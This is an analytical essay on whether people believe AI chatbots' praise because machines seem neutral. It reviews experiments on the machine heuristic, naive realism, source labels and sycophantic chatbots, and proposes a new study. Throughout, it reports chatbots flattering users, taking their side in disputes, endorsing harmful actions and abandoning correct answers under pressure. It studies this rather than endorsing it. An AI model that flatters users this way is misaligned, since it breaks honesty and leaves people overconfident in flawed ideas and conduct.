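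In the paper's regression, the human author's predicted advantage is 0.95 − 0.22 × belief, in points on a seven-point trust scale, with belief also scored from 1 to 7. Someone who scores 2 on the belief would trust the journalist's article about half a point more, and someone who scores 6 would trust the algorithm's about 0.4 points more. Someone who scores 4.3, somewhat above the average participant's 3.8, would trust both equally.

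In this kind of regression, the 0.95 is the predicted gap in trust for someone with a belief score of zero, which is below the bottom of the scale. At the average score the gap is only about 0.1. Wischnewski and Krämer instead take the 0.95 to mean that people generally trusted the human more once the analysis accounted for their beliefs. The participants also answered the questions about machines after reading the article, so some may have rated machines highly because the article was convincing and attributed to an algorithm.

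In the same experiment, participants who agreed with an article trusted it less if they thought an algorithm had written it, while the authorship label made no difference to those who disagreed. This allows a rough comparison with praise, which people usually want to agree with. If praise works the same way, people would believe it a little less when it is labeled as coming from a machine, which is the opposite of what the neutrality explanation predicts.

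People still favour what they already believe when a story is labelled as machine-written. Jia and Johnson had 351 Americans read stories about gun control and abortion. Participants found stories on their own side more credible, whether the stated author was an algorithm or a human.

In *Normalizing AI* (Jung, Piercy and Spence, 2026), 233 participants saw a tweet making an accurate or inaccurate factual claim, on the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who endorsed the machine heuristic rated the source as more credible, more objective and less biased, and the claim as more accurate. Whether the profile belonged to a human or an AI had no significant effect in the sample as a whole.

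The correlation between belief and objectivity is weak support for the explanation because the label had no effect. Some people may trust any source more readily, or choose higher numbers on every question. They would then endorse the machine heuristic and rate tweets as objective without one causing the other. Sundar and Kim's result is more persuasive because believers in the heuristic showed greater trust only in the machine. Wischnewski and Krämer's result falls in between, since each extra point of belief went with about 0.3 points more trust in the algorithm's article and 0.1 more in the journalist's.

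Jung and colleagues found a difference between the human and AI profiles among people who believed strongly in the machine heuristic. They looked for it only after the main analysis, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it. They suggest that people still recognize whether a source is human or AI but no longer consistently prefer either. If that is right, the machine heuristic may have described people's reactions to computers better in 2001 than it does now.

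### Whether people think about the machine at all

Eun-Ju Lee, a communication scholar at Seoul National University who also wrote the 2009 paper on flattering computers, raised a more basic objection in a 2024 article and explained it in an interview with Jih-Hsuan Tammy Lin, published in *Minding the source* (Lin and Chang, 2025). An older line of research holds that people respond to computers as they would to people when they aren't thinking much. But that is also when mental shortcuts should have the most influence. The same inattentive user would therefore both treat the computer like a person and judge it by a special rule for machines.

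Lee proposes that people apply the machine heuristic only when they are paying attention to the source, which they do when something unexpected happens. Otherwise they respond much as they would to a human. She says this model still needs testing and could be wrong.

Waddell's results fit half of her proposal. The byline affected readers only when a notice had drawn attention to the author, as expected if people must notice a machine before applying a rule about machines. But readers who noticed the machine trusted it less. Paying attention may bring to mind whatever a person thinks about machines, including that they write badly.

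Lee's model makes it harder to explain the persuasiveness of AI praise by the machine heuristic. Suppose a user has spent half an hour developing an idea with a chatbot, and it tells her that the idea is excellent. She knows that it is a program, but the conversation has gone smoothly and she hasn't had reason to think about that. On Lee's account, she would respond to the compliment much as she would to one from a person, and the machine heuristic would have little to do with it. If the chatbot forgot what she had told it five minutes earlier, she would remember that it is a machine, but the lapse would do little to improve her opinion of its judgment.

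### Numbers, dating advice and research ideas

People's trust in a machine also depends on the task. In experiments published in 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore gave people numerical advice and told them it came from either an algorithm or other people. Participants moved their estimates further towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, an effect the researchers called algorithm appreciation. The tasks included guessing a person's weight from a photograph and predicting how a song would do in the charts. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than ordinary participants did, so researchers judging work in their own field may react differently from the general public.

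In a 2015 paper, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described the opposite reaction, algorithm aversion. They found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. The algorithm was the better forecaster, so people did worse by giving up on it.

People develop this kind of aversion only if they see the mistake. Someone who relies on a forecast soon finds out whether it was right. If a chatbot praises a bad research idea, the researcher may not discover that the idea was bad until she has spent a year on it, and even then she can blame the execution or the reviewers. People may therefore stop trusting a chatbot that makes arithmetic mistakes but keep believing one that overpraises them.

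Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann showed in 2019 that people's willingness to take a computer's advice depends on the subject. *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates* (English, Denison and Friedman, 2022) reports their finding that people were about equally willing to take financial advice from a human or a computer, but greatly preferred a human for dating advice. They saw financial decisions as depending on facts and dating as partly subjective. The 2022 paper also cites evidence that people expect machines to treat every case alike and to miss what is distinctive about each one. Patients, for example, thought a computer would be worse than a doctor at recognizing what was unique about their condition.

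However, in one task used by Logg and colleagues, people predicted how attracted one person would be to another, and they still gave more weight to the algorithm's advice. The results may differ because Castelo and colleagues mainly studied which adviser people would trust or choose, while Logg and colleagues measured how far people changed their estimates after seeing a number. A person may say she would never ask a computer about romance and still change her estimate when it gives her one. Similarly, someone who says a chatbot can't judge ideas could still be influenced by its judgment of one.

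English and colleagues ran six experiments, with 2,664 participants in total, on how people expect a computer to reach a verdict. In the first four, a bus had killed a woman's dog and the evidence pointed to the Blue Bus Company. Participants thought a computer judge was more likely than a human judge to find the company guilty on the same evidence. In one experiment, the average rating was 5.30 out of 7 for the computer and 4.61 for the human.

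In one version of the fifth experiment, a taxi rushed an injured woman to hospital and the judge had to decide whether to reward the company. Participants thought a computer was more likely than a person to give the reward too, by half a point, compared with 0.88 points for punishment. Praise from a machine would be impressive if people expected machines to be harsh, but participants seem to expect a computer to act on whatever evidence it has, where a person might hold back. Someone who expects the same of a chatbot should also expect it to call an idea excellent from a short, one-sided description. She could consider it completely neutral and still think its false-praise rate is high.

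Praise for a research idea usually mixes factual claims, such as "Nobody has tried this," with judgments of taste, such as "This is a beautiful question." Many people would trust a program to make the first kind of statement, which is about the published literature, while the second is closer to dating advice. The evidence that trust in machines varies by task suggests that the machine heuristic should make the first compliment more persuasive than the second, although none of these experiments compared them.

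Under the formula for updating on praise, even sincere praise is weak evidence if the judge has poor taste. Suppose the researcher with 100 ideas, 20 of them good, thinks a chatbot is perfectly sincere but can barely tell good ideas from bad ones. She expects it to praise 60% of the good ideas and 50% of the bad ones, which makes 12 good ideas and 40 bad ones. Its praise should raise her belief that an idea is good from 0.20 to 0.23, about as much as the kind friend's praise did, even though she doesn't suspect the chatbot of flattery.

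A chatbot's replies can make a matter of taste look factual. Castelo and colleagues found that people trusted algorithms more with a task when the researchers made the task seem more objective. A chatbot that gives an idea 9 out of 10 for originality may have the same effect, because a score looks like a measurement. No experiment described here tested this with praise, but a new one easily could, by giving all participants the same favourable opinion from an AI, adding a score for half of them, and comparing how much each group's confidence rises.

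## How agreement itself makes a chatbot seem objective

According to the perceived neutrality explanation, a user believes a chatbot's praise because she thinks the chatbot is objective. But she could also decide that it is objective because it praised her idea and so agreed with her. In both cases, the people most swayed by praise would tend to call the chatbot objective, so we can't determine from that pattern alone which explanation is right.

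### Taking one's own view for the facts

Naive realism is the tendency to assume that one sees things as they are. Someone who assumes this expects any fair-minded person to agree with her. She looks for an explanation only when somebody disagrees, and bias is an obvious one. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that people see others as more prone to bias than themselves partly because other people's judgments sometimes differ from their own.

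In a classic study from the 1980s, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television coverage of the 1982 massacre in Beirut's refugee camps. Each side thought the coverage was biased against it. The students seem to have judged its fairness by how far it departed from their own views. If people judge chatbots the same way, someone with strong opinions will see an even-handed answer as slanted, and may see an answer that leans her way as neutral.

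The bias blind spot is the tendency to notice how a bias affects other people but miss its effect on oneself. Pronin, Lin and Ross demonstrated it in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002) with an experiment that gave some students feedback resembling praise. Twenty pairs of Stanford students took what they thought was a test of social intelligence, matching photographs to self-descriptions. The experimenter then randomly gave one student in each pair a score at the 80th percentile and the other a score at the 30th.

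All the students took the same test, and their scores were invented. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score rated the test as more valid than the student with the low score did. The average validity ratings in those pairs were 4.53 out of 7 after a high score and 2.13 after a low one. This gap overstates the effect because it leaves out the five pairs that did not show it.

The researchers then described this self-serving tendency to the students and asked how much each person's score had influenced his or her rating of the test. Students thought the score had influenced their partner (4.30) more than themselves (3.57). Most of the difference came from the students who had done well. They gave themselves 3.67 and their unsuccessful partners 5.00. They noticed hurt pride in someone who rejected the test more easily than the effect of good news on their own opinion of it. A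 chatbot user who has just been complimented is in much the same position as these successful students.

Pronin (2007) points out that people rely heavily on introspection to decide whether they are biased, although bias tends to operate outside awareness. If the user asks herself whether she believes the compliment only because it is pleasant, she may find no sign that she does, even if she does.

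It can be reasonable to trust a source more because it agrees with you. Suppose a user is 90% sure that her idea is good, and thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be fair or careless. A fair chatbot praises 95% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones, while a careless one praises half of all ideas, good or bad. From her point of view, a fair chatbot has an 87.5% chance of praising her idea and a careless one has a 50% chance. Praise should therefore raise her confidence that the chatbot is fair from 50% to 64%, and criticism should lower it to 20%.

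Criticism would help the user tell the fair judge from a flatterer, but praise would not, because a flatterer praises even more readily. If the flatterer praises 95% of good ideas and 80% of bad ones, criticism should raise the user's confidence that the chatbot is fair from 50% to 66%. Praise is some evidence that a chatbot isn't careless or hostile, so someone who calls it unbiased after a compliment may mean only that it wasn't biased against them.

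### Chatbots that take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments, with 3,285 participants in total, on how people judge political chatbots that agree or disagree with them. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with a version instructed to validate their perspective, one with a version instructed to question their beliefs, and one with the default version. A control group chatted about owning cats and dogs.

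The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. It also separated chatbots that supplied facts from chatbots that only validated or disagreed.

Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones, which kept challenging them, as highly biased. The first result is more surprising, because the sycophantic chatbots had been instructed to take the participants' side. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so the difference in perceived bias must have come from how the chatbots behaved.

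That difference could mean that agreement made one chatbot look fairer, that disagreement made the other look less fair, or both. In the example of the fair and careless judges, criticism lowered the chatbot's perceived fairness by 30 percentage points, while praise raised it by only 14. Disagreement may therefore account for much of the difference.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot also made people's political attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, while the disagreeable one made them 2.28 points less extreme. In the third experiment, the two kinds of chatbot differed in their effect on extremity only when they supplied facts. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. People thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased, and one-sided facts from those chatbots hardened their views,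 but the experiments don't show that views hardened because people thought the chatbots were unbiased.

People can recognize sycophancy when someone asks them about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones (d = 2.32). In conversations about moral questions, their average ratings for uncritical agreement were 4.36 for the highly sycophantic chatbots and 2.39 for the less sycophantic ones. This is compatible with the results of Rathje and colleagues if people notice the agreement but don't count it as bias. A user can notice that a chatbot agreed with everything she said and also think that everything she said was right. Being asked may also have made participants notice sycophancy they would otherwise have overlooked.

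Agreeing with users does not always earn a chatbot the most trust. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports average trust of 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced the user's opinion and 4.56 for one that opposed it. The balanced and reinforcing chatbots both scored significantly higher than the opposing one. This suggests that people do not always mistake balance for hostility.

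One participant said the opposing chatbot seemed unreliable because it had adopted her opinion after she questioned it once. Agreement can look like giving in when it follows a challenge. But a chatbot that praises an idea usually does so in its first reply, before the user has seen it hold any other opinion, so the praise can pass for independent judgment.

### Less trust for the more accurate assistant

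Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four personas of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their standing instructions. They instructed the objective persona to put accuracy before agreement and to keep its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. They instructed the soft-sycophantic persona to lead with agreement and raise concerns gently, and the hard-sycophantic persona never to tell users they were wrong. The baseline had no added instructions.

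The researchers first tested the personas without human participants. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a different answer, the objective persona ended with the correct answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline, 44.7% for the soft-sycophantic persona and 8.7% for the hard-sycophantic persona. All four scored between 53% and 55% on a general test without such pressure, so the instructions had changed the model's responses to disagreement much more than its general accuracy.

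Another test compared the personas' feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems with and without a claim of authorship from the user, such as "I wrote". Excluding ties, the claim made the baseline's feedback more positive in 79.5% of comparisons and the objective persona's in 64.4%. Since 50% would mean no overall tilt, even the persona instructed to be objective tended to give more positive feedback when users claimed authorship.

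In the first user study, 200 people in the United States each talked with one of the personas about stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, average trust was 3.73 for the objective persona and 4.26 for the baseline. People also found the objective persona less respectful than each of the others, rating it 3.66, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic one. The two sycophantic personas did not score significantly better than the baseline, perhaps because the baseline already agreed with users so often.

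Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of the discussions, and this rate did not differ significantly between personas. They trusted the objective persona less, but the study did not detect a difference in how often it influenced them. With only about 50 participants per persona, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

In the second study, 198 other people got feedback on two emails, one about a headphone order that had gone wrong and the other about noisy neighbours. They wrote a draft, consulted their assigned persona at least twice and revised the draft themselves. People with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the baseline, but the final emails did not differ significantly in quality, as graded by the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. The ratings of trust and respect come only from the policy discussions, so they don't show what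 people think of a frank critic of their own writing.

The study doesn't show that people knowingly preferred a less accurate assistant, because participants never saw the accuracy results and the policy questions had no agreed answers. The objective persona also had instructions to be direct and skip unnecessary praise, while the sycophantic ones had instructions to be warm. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of agreement from the effect of tone.

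Trust is also different from perceived objectivity. Naveed and Fain came closer to measuring perceived objectivity when they asked participants whether the chatbot had considered multiple perspectives fairly, but they do not report the answers.

### A favourable verdict looks fairer

Tone cannot explain the findings of *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020), because participants saw only a verdict. The participants worked on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They read about an algorithm that would decide which workers received a qualification giving access to tasks that often pay more. Each participant then saw either "pass" or "fail", chosen at random.

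Participants who passed thought the algorithm was fairer. The researchers also varied whether it made similar numbers of errors for different demographic groups or many more for some. Participants thought the algorithm was fairer when it wasn't biased against a group, but passing had a larger effect. A biased algorithm could therefore get a higher fairness rating from someone who passed than an unbiased one got from someone who failed.

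A favourable result had less effect on people with more education, so academic researchers might be less susceptible than most people. However, nobody in this experiment was judging a verdict on their own ideas.

People do something similar with human judges. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 209 litigants in which those who received favourable outcomes saw court officials as fairer. A compliment could therefore make a chatbot seem objective even to a user with no special faith in machines.

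This effect should be strongest for users who already think well of their ideas. If a researcher privately thinks her proposal is poor, praise contradicts her view, so naive realism would not lead her to see the chatbot as fair. She might still want the praise to be true and think better of its source for that reason. An experiment could distinguish these two explanations by asking people how good they think their idea is and, separately, how much they hope it is good.

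### Why a rating taken afterwards cannot settle the matter

Suppose 100 people read the same compliment about their business ideas, and half of them badly wanted to hear it. This half raise their estimate of the chance of success by 20 percentage points and rate the chatbot's objectivity 6 out of 7. The others raise their estimate by 5 points and rate its objectivity 4. The praise has four times as much influence on the people who rate the chatbot more objective, but perceived objectivity causes none of that difference. A warning about how developers train chatbots could lower every objectivity rating to 2 without changing the influence of the praise.

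PsyPost reported that people who consulted flattering chatbots about their quarrels often called them fair and honest. Here too, it is unclear whether people believed the chatbots because they seemed fair, or thought they were fair because the chatbots took their side.

Researchers could use mediation analysis to estimate how much of the praise's influence passes through perceived objectivity. But they would have to assume that perceived objectivity came before the change in belief, which is the point in dispute.

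Asking participants whether the compliment affected their rating would not help much. In another study in *The Bias Blind Spot*, 79 of 91 students rated themselves more favourably than the average student at their university. After reading a description of this tendency, only 24% of the 79 accepted that their ratings had been too favourable.

Measuring perceived objectivity before the chatbot gives any praise would rule out the praise as the cause of that perception. But people who trust chatbots in general might both rate them as objective and believe what they say, so a correlation might not mean that perceived objectivity makes praise more persuasive.

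The two directions can also reinforce each other. If a chatbot praises a researcher's idea on Monday, she may start to see it as a fair judge, and that belief may make its praise more persuasive on Thursday. An experiment with a single conversation would miss this. If she rated the chatbot's objectivity on Wednesday, before the second round of praise, her rating would already include the effect of the first.

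### Setting perceived objectivity at random

Some evidence suggests that people are more receptive to sources they see as neutral. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) cites earlier research in which people saw AI sources as less biased and less intent on persuading them than human sources, and were therefore more receptive to opposing views. Agreement probably does not explain why the AI sources seemed neutral in that research, since people did not share the views presented.

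DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* because they randomly varied perceived bias before the conversation. Each of their 2,144 American participants held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, and ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it over three rounds. Beforehand, some participants saw a blank screen and others read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. The strongest version of this message also showed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

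On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points among people who saw the blank screen and by 0.86 among those who saw the strongest warning, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28%. Another group read that ChatGPT had a bias in no particular direction and that developers try to correct it. The partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than this general one did.

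Making a chatbot seem less neutral can reduce its influence, at least when it argues against the user. Participants who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, apparently to defend their views, rather than simply dismissing ChatGPT. Users have no such reason to argue with a compliment, so a warning about flattery may have to work in some other way.

In an experiment on praise, participants could first estimate the probability that one of their own ideas is good. Before a chatbot judges the idea, a randomly chosen half would read that its developers trained it to match blind reviews by experts. The other half would read that its developers trained it on ratings that favour pleasing replies. Both messages would describe the chatbot as equally able to tell strong ideas from weak ones. Participants would then rate its objectivity, to check that the messages had worked.

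Next, the chatbot would praise or criticise the idea, again at random and in fixed wording. Participants would estimate the probability and rate the chatbot's objectivity a second time. If perceived objectivity makes praise persuasive, praise should raise the estimates more among people who read about the blind reviews. If agreement makes a chatbot seem objective, the second objectivity rating should be higher after praise than after criticism, whichever message people read. Both results could occur together.

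Including criticism would also help to show whether the messages had changed beliefs about the chatbot's honesty or about its competence. Take the researcher with 100 ideas, 20 of them good. Suppose that a good judge likes 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones, that a poor judge likes 60% and 50%, and that a judge criticises any idea it does not praise. She should then put the probability that an idea is good at these values:

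| What she believes about the chatbot | After praise | After criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Good judge that says what it thinks | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Good judge that also praises three quarters of the ideas it dislikes | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Poor judge that says what it thinks | 0.23 | 0.17 |

People who suspect a chatbot of flattery should be less swayed by its praise but just as swayed by its criticism, while people who suspect it is incompetent should be less swayed by both. If the message about pleasing replies made people less swayed by both, it probably made them doubt the chatbot's ability as well as its honesty, and the experimenters would need to reword it.

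The first objectivity rating could affect the result. Campbell and Kirmani's work on salespeople suggests that people discount flattery when they think of a motive for it, and a question about objectivity might make them think of one. Half the participants in each group should therefore go straight from the message to the verdict, to test whether the question changes how much the praise persuades.

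## Whether praise has more influence when people think a machine wrote it

If a chatbot's praise is persuasive because machines seem neutral, the same praise should have more influence when people think an AI wrote it, and more influence on people who see its source as objective. Myra Cheng and her colleagues gathered evidence on both predictions in one experiment, described in the March 2026 *Science* version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*.

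The replies in the experiment told people that they had behaved well in a quarrel, rather than that their research ideas were good. But friends have much the same motive for praising someone's work as for taking their side in a quarrel, so a source that seems neutral should have a similar advantage when it praises work.

### The same reply from a person or an AI

The paper reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the first two, participants read about one of four conflicts and imagined that they were the person telling the story. The conflicts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. In each case, forum users had answered yes and GPT-4o had answered no.

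Participants did not know the forum's verdict. They read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong, then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. Finally, they rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.

The first experiment, with 804 participants, also varied whether the reply sounded like a close friend or was neutral and machine-like. People whose reply took their side rated themselves 2.07 points more in the right than people who read a critical reply, and the tone made no significant difference.

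The second experiment, with 801 participants, tested whether the stated source of a reply mattered. Cheng and colleagues used only the machine-like replies. They told some participants that an AI system had written the reply and others that another person had, although AI wrote all of them. Replies that took the participant's side raised participants' ratings of how right they were by 1.55 points and lowered their willingness to make amends by 1.04 points. The label had no significant effect on either rating and did not significantly change the effect of sycophancy on either one.

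The first prediction concerns the last of these results. If people find approval more convincing from a source that seems neutral, the gap between those who read an approving reply and those who read a critical one should be wider when the reply is labeled as AI. The researchers did not find a wider gap, but a rough calculation suggests that the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a point, about a third of the whole effect. The calculation is based on the 95% confidence interval for the effect of sycophancy, which runs from 1.21 to 1.88, and on the fact that comparing two effects takes more data than estimating one.

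The label did affect participants' ratings. They gave the supposed human 1.09 points more for moral trust (qualities such as truthfulness and integrity) and 0.56 more for performance trust (qualities such as dependability). They also rated the human's reply as better and said they would be more likely to use that source again. Participants trusted the AI less but followed it about as much.

The label could also have shown no effect because two opposing effects offset each other, if participants thought the AI was more objective than a person but less wise or less caring. Comparing the objectivity ratings under the two labels would help settle this, but the main article does not report that comparison.

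In the third experiment, the live-chat study, sycophancy also made people more certain they were right. All 800 participants knew they were talking to an AI, so the experiment cannot show whether a person who took their side would have influenced them less.

### What the objectivity ratings can show

In the second experiment, participants also rated how objective their adviser was, and sycophancy had a larger effect on those who gave higher ratings. For each one-unit rise in perceived objectivity, the effect of sycophancy changed by 0.72 for self-rated rightness and by −0.52 for willingness to make amends.

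The main article does not define the unit. If it is one standard deviation, a reply that took the participant's side would raise people's ratings of how right they were by about 0.8 points if their objectivity rating was one standard deviation below average, and by about 2.3 points if it was one standard deviation above. Their willingness to make amends would fall by about 0.5 and 1.6 points, respectively.

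This fits the second prediction, but the researchers could not assign perceived objectivity at random, and approval can make an adviser seem objective. Approval is probably not the only reason participants saw their chatbot as objective, since according to the paper's 2025 preprint, they called it objective about as often when it had criticised them as when it had taken their side.

The coefficients also cover both labels, and they suggest that people are more influenced by an adviser they see as objective, whether they think it is a person or a machine. The explanation also requires that people see machines as more objective, which the coefficients do not show.

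The experiment also compared approval only with criticism, not with a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies but found that readers often took them as approval. Suppose that everyone who reads an approving reply rates their own rightness at 5, whatever they think of the adviser. Among people who read a critical reply, those who see the adviser as objective rate themselves at 3 and the rest at 4. Sycophancy would then appear to raise ratings by 2 points among people who see the adviser as objective and by 1 point among everyone else, even though perceived objectivity made criticism more persuasive and had no effect on the influence of approval.

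In the first experiment, sycophancy had more effect on people with positive attitudes towards AI, with a coefficient of 0.30 for self-rated rightness. The reply someone has just read probably affects their general attitude to AI less than it affects their rating of one adviser. But people may like AI because they find it useful or clever, without thinking it is neutral.

### Advice from real people

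Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted an adviser more if they thought it was human. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found the opposite when they compared a chatbot with real people.

Participants in their study had a chance to win £97 in a lottery and decided beforehand how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, with another participant or with nobody. They told everyone truthfully whether they would be talking to a person or an AI. The final sample of 572 included the people who gave the advice.

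Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than the human advisers (5.64 out of 7 versus 4.35, d = 0.92). They also rated it as more sycophantic (d = 0.63) and more rational (d = 0.98), on a rationality scale that included statements about objectivity, such as whether the adviser would "objectively consider all of the facts". The sycophancy scale measured whether participants thought the adviser had agreed with their first opinion and offered reassurance, so a high score does not mean that they thought the agreement was excessive.

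The transcripts confirm that the chatbot was more agreeable. It explicitly or implicitly affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Open challenges were rare, occurring in 0% of conversations with the chatbot and 3% of those with people.

Participants donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but none of these differences was significant. Donations are a poor measure of how much approval influences people, because someone who plans to give £20 and hears that this is a fine amount might become surer of her decision but has no reason to change it.

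Maier and colleagues also measured confidence, which was almost the same after talking to the chatbot (82.7) as after talking to a person (83.4). The data were about 7.5 times more likely under the hypothesis that both advisers affected confidence equally than under the alternative the researchers tested. Participants trusted the chatbot more, and it approved of their plans more often, but they did not end up more confident. Most people may already feel sure about how much they want to give away, which would leave little room for approval to raise their confidence. Approval might have more effect on a researcher with an untested idea, who has more to be unsure about.

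### Why the two studies disagree about trust

Cheng and colleagues changed only the label, not the text, so any difference in trust must have come from what participants believed about the author. Maier and colleagues compared real conversations, in which the chatbot and the human advisers differed in many ways. The chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 64.5 for the human advisers. It was also more likely to give facts about the charity, say how it would split the money and explain its reasons.

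The results are compatible if people like what chatbots write but think less of it when they know a chatbot wrote it. In the conversations about donations, the better text could have outweighed the dislike of the label. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, both groups read the same text, so only the dislike of the label could have made a difference between them.

A 2024 experiment by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak supports this reading because it varied the real author and the stated author separately. Participants described a situation they were dealing with and received a reply from an AI or a person, with an author label that was sometimes false. They felt more heard when an AI had written the reply, but less heard when they believed an AI had written it.

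The human advisers also differed. Maier and colleagues recruited anonymous strangers who mostly sent short messages. Cheng and colleagues' supposed human appeared to have written a considered answer to someone else's problem. Participants may have trusted that person partly because of the effort, in which case their trust would be weak evidence of how people respond to a stranger who types two lines. Neither adviser much resembles a friend or colleague who knows the work.

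Labels can also fail because people do not believe them. In the donation study, everyone who talked to the chatbot knew it was a chatbot, but only 64% of those who talked to a real person believed it was a person. The main results were the same among participants who believed the label. Still, experimenters who falsely tell participants that their adviser is human should check how many believe it, because about a third of the participants in this study doubted it when it was true.

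### How often people take each other's side

Maier and colleagues also criticise how Cheng and colleagues compared AI models with people. Before running the experiments, Cheng and colleagues gave 11,587 queries to 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3. They counted how often a reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, leaving out replies that took no clear position.

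People endorsed the user's actions in 39% of 3,027 general requests for advice, and the models did so 48% more, which appears to mean 48 percentage points. The models also took the user's side in 51% of 2,000 disputes from r/AmITheAsshole. The human figure there was 0% because the researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In 6,560 statements about harmful behaviour, the models endorsed 47% of the actions described, which included pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

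Maier and colleagues object that nearly all of the human answers came from Reddit, where people expect argument. Someone who posts about a dispute there may get a harsher reply than from people she knows, which would make the models look more sycophantic by comparison. Cheng and colleagues accept that Reddit has its own norms, but report that their conclusions held under other standards, including the judgments of paid online workers. Some of the human answers to general questions also came from professional advice columnists.

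The donation study leaves little doubt that chatbots affirm people more often than human advisers do. Its human advisers had instructions similar to the chatbot's and chatted privately with one person, yet they affirmed much less often. The size of the difference is still uncertain because the figures of 87% and 47% include implicit approval, such as advice that builds on the person's plan. Cheng and colleagues' main figures leave out implicit approval, and according to their 2025 preprint, checks against human raters could not reliably separate it from a neutral reply.

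This dispute does not affect the label experiment, since participants under both labels read the same replies. It matters more for how much people should discount a chatbot's approval. If friends take each other's side nearly as often as chatbots do, a chatbot's approval is not much weaker evidence than a friend's. Reddit users and paid strangers are both probably less indulgent than friends.

### Labels on political messages and arguments

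Other researchers have tested source labels on persuasive messages. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told the message came from an expert AI model, some were told it came from a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label.

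The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Support rose 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human label, but the difference was not significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.89 points in favour of the human label to 0.80 in favour of the AI label, so an AI advantage of more than 0.8 points, or about 8% of the average effect, is unlikely. Among participants who believed the labels, the human label's advantage was slightly larger but fell just short of significance. Older participants responded significantly less to the AI label than to the human one.

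Because both labels mentioned expertise, the results might not apply to an ordinary chatbot and an ordinary person. But they are strong evidence against the idea that people find a message much more persuasive simply because they think a machine wrote it.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether labelling a chatbot as an AI or an "expert" changed how well it persuaded people. GPT-4o tried to talk 955 people out of a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief over two rounds of conversation. The researchers told participants that they were talking to either an AI or an "expert", without saying that the expert was human. Confidence fell by 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, and the label made no significant difference. In the expert group, 45% of participants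 later wrote about the expert in terms that clearly implied a person, while 21% suspected an AI.

A similar experiment on COVID-19, reported in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), had a different result. The researchers expected the AI label to help, partly because of the machine heuristic. All 554 participants had negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine. Some of them debated Claude Sonnet 4 about a conspiracy theory they believed, with Claude labelled as either an AI or a human. To make the human label convincing, the researchers gave the supposed person a backstory and added typing delays and occasional spelling mistakes.

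Participants' confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points under the AI label and about 13 under the human label. They also saw the AI as less neutral than the supposed human (d = 0.52). This difference in perceived neutrality statistically accounted for roughly two thirds of the human label's larger effect.

The explanation from perceived neutrality assumes both that seeming neutral makes a partner more persuasive and that AI seems more neutral than a human. Consistent with the first assumption, people who saw their debating partner as neutral tended to change their minds more. In the AI group, people who believed more strongly in the machine heuristic also saw the AI as more neutral (r = 0.51) and changed their minds more (r = 0.33). But contrary to the second assumption, participants on average did not see the AI as the more neutral partner, so any advantage from seeming neutral went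 to the human.

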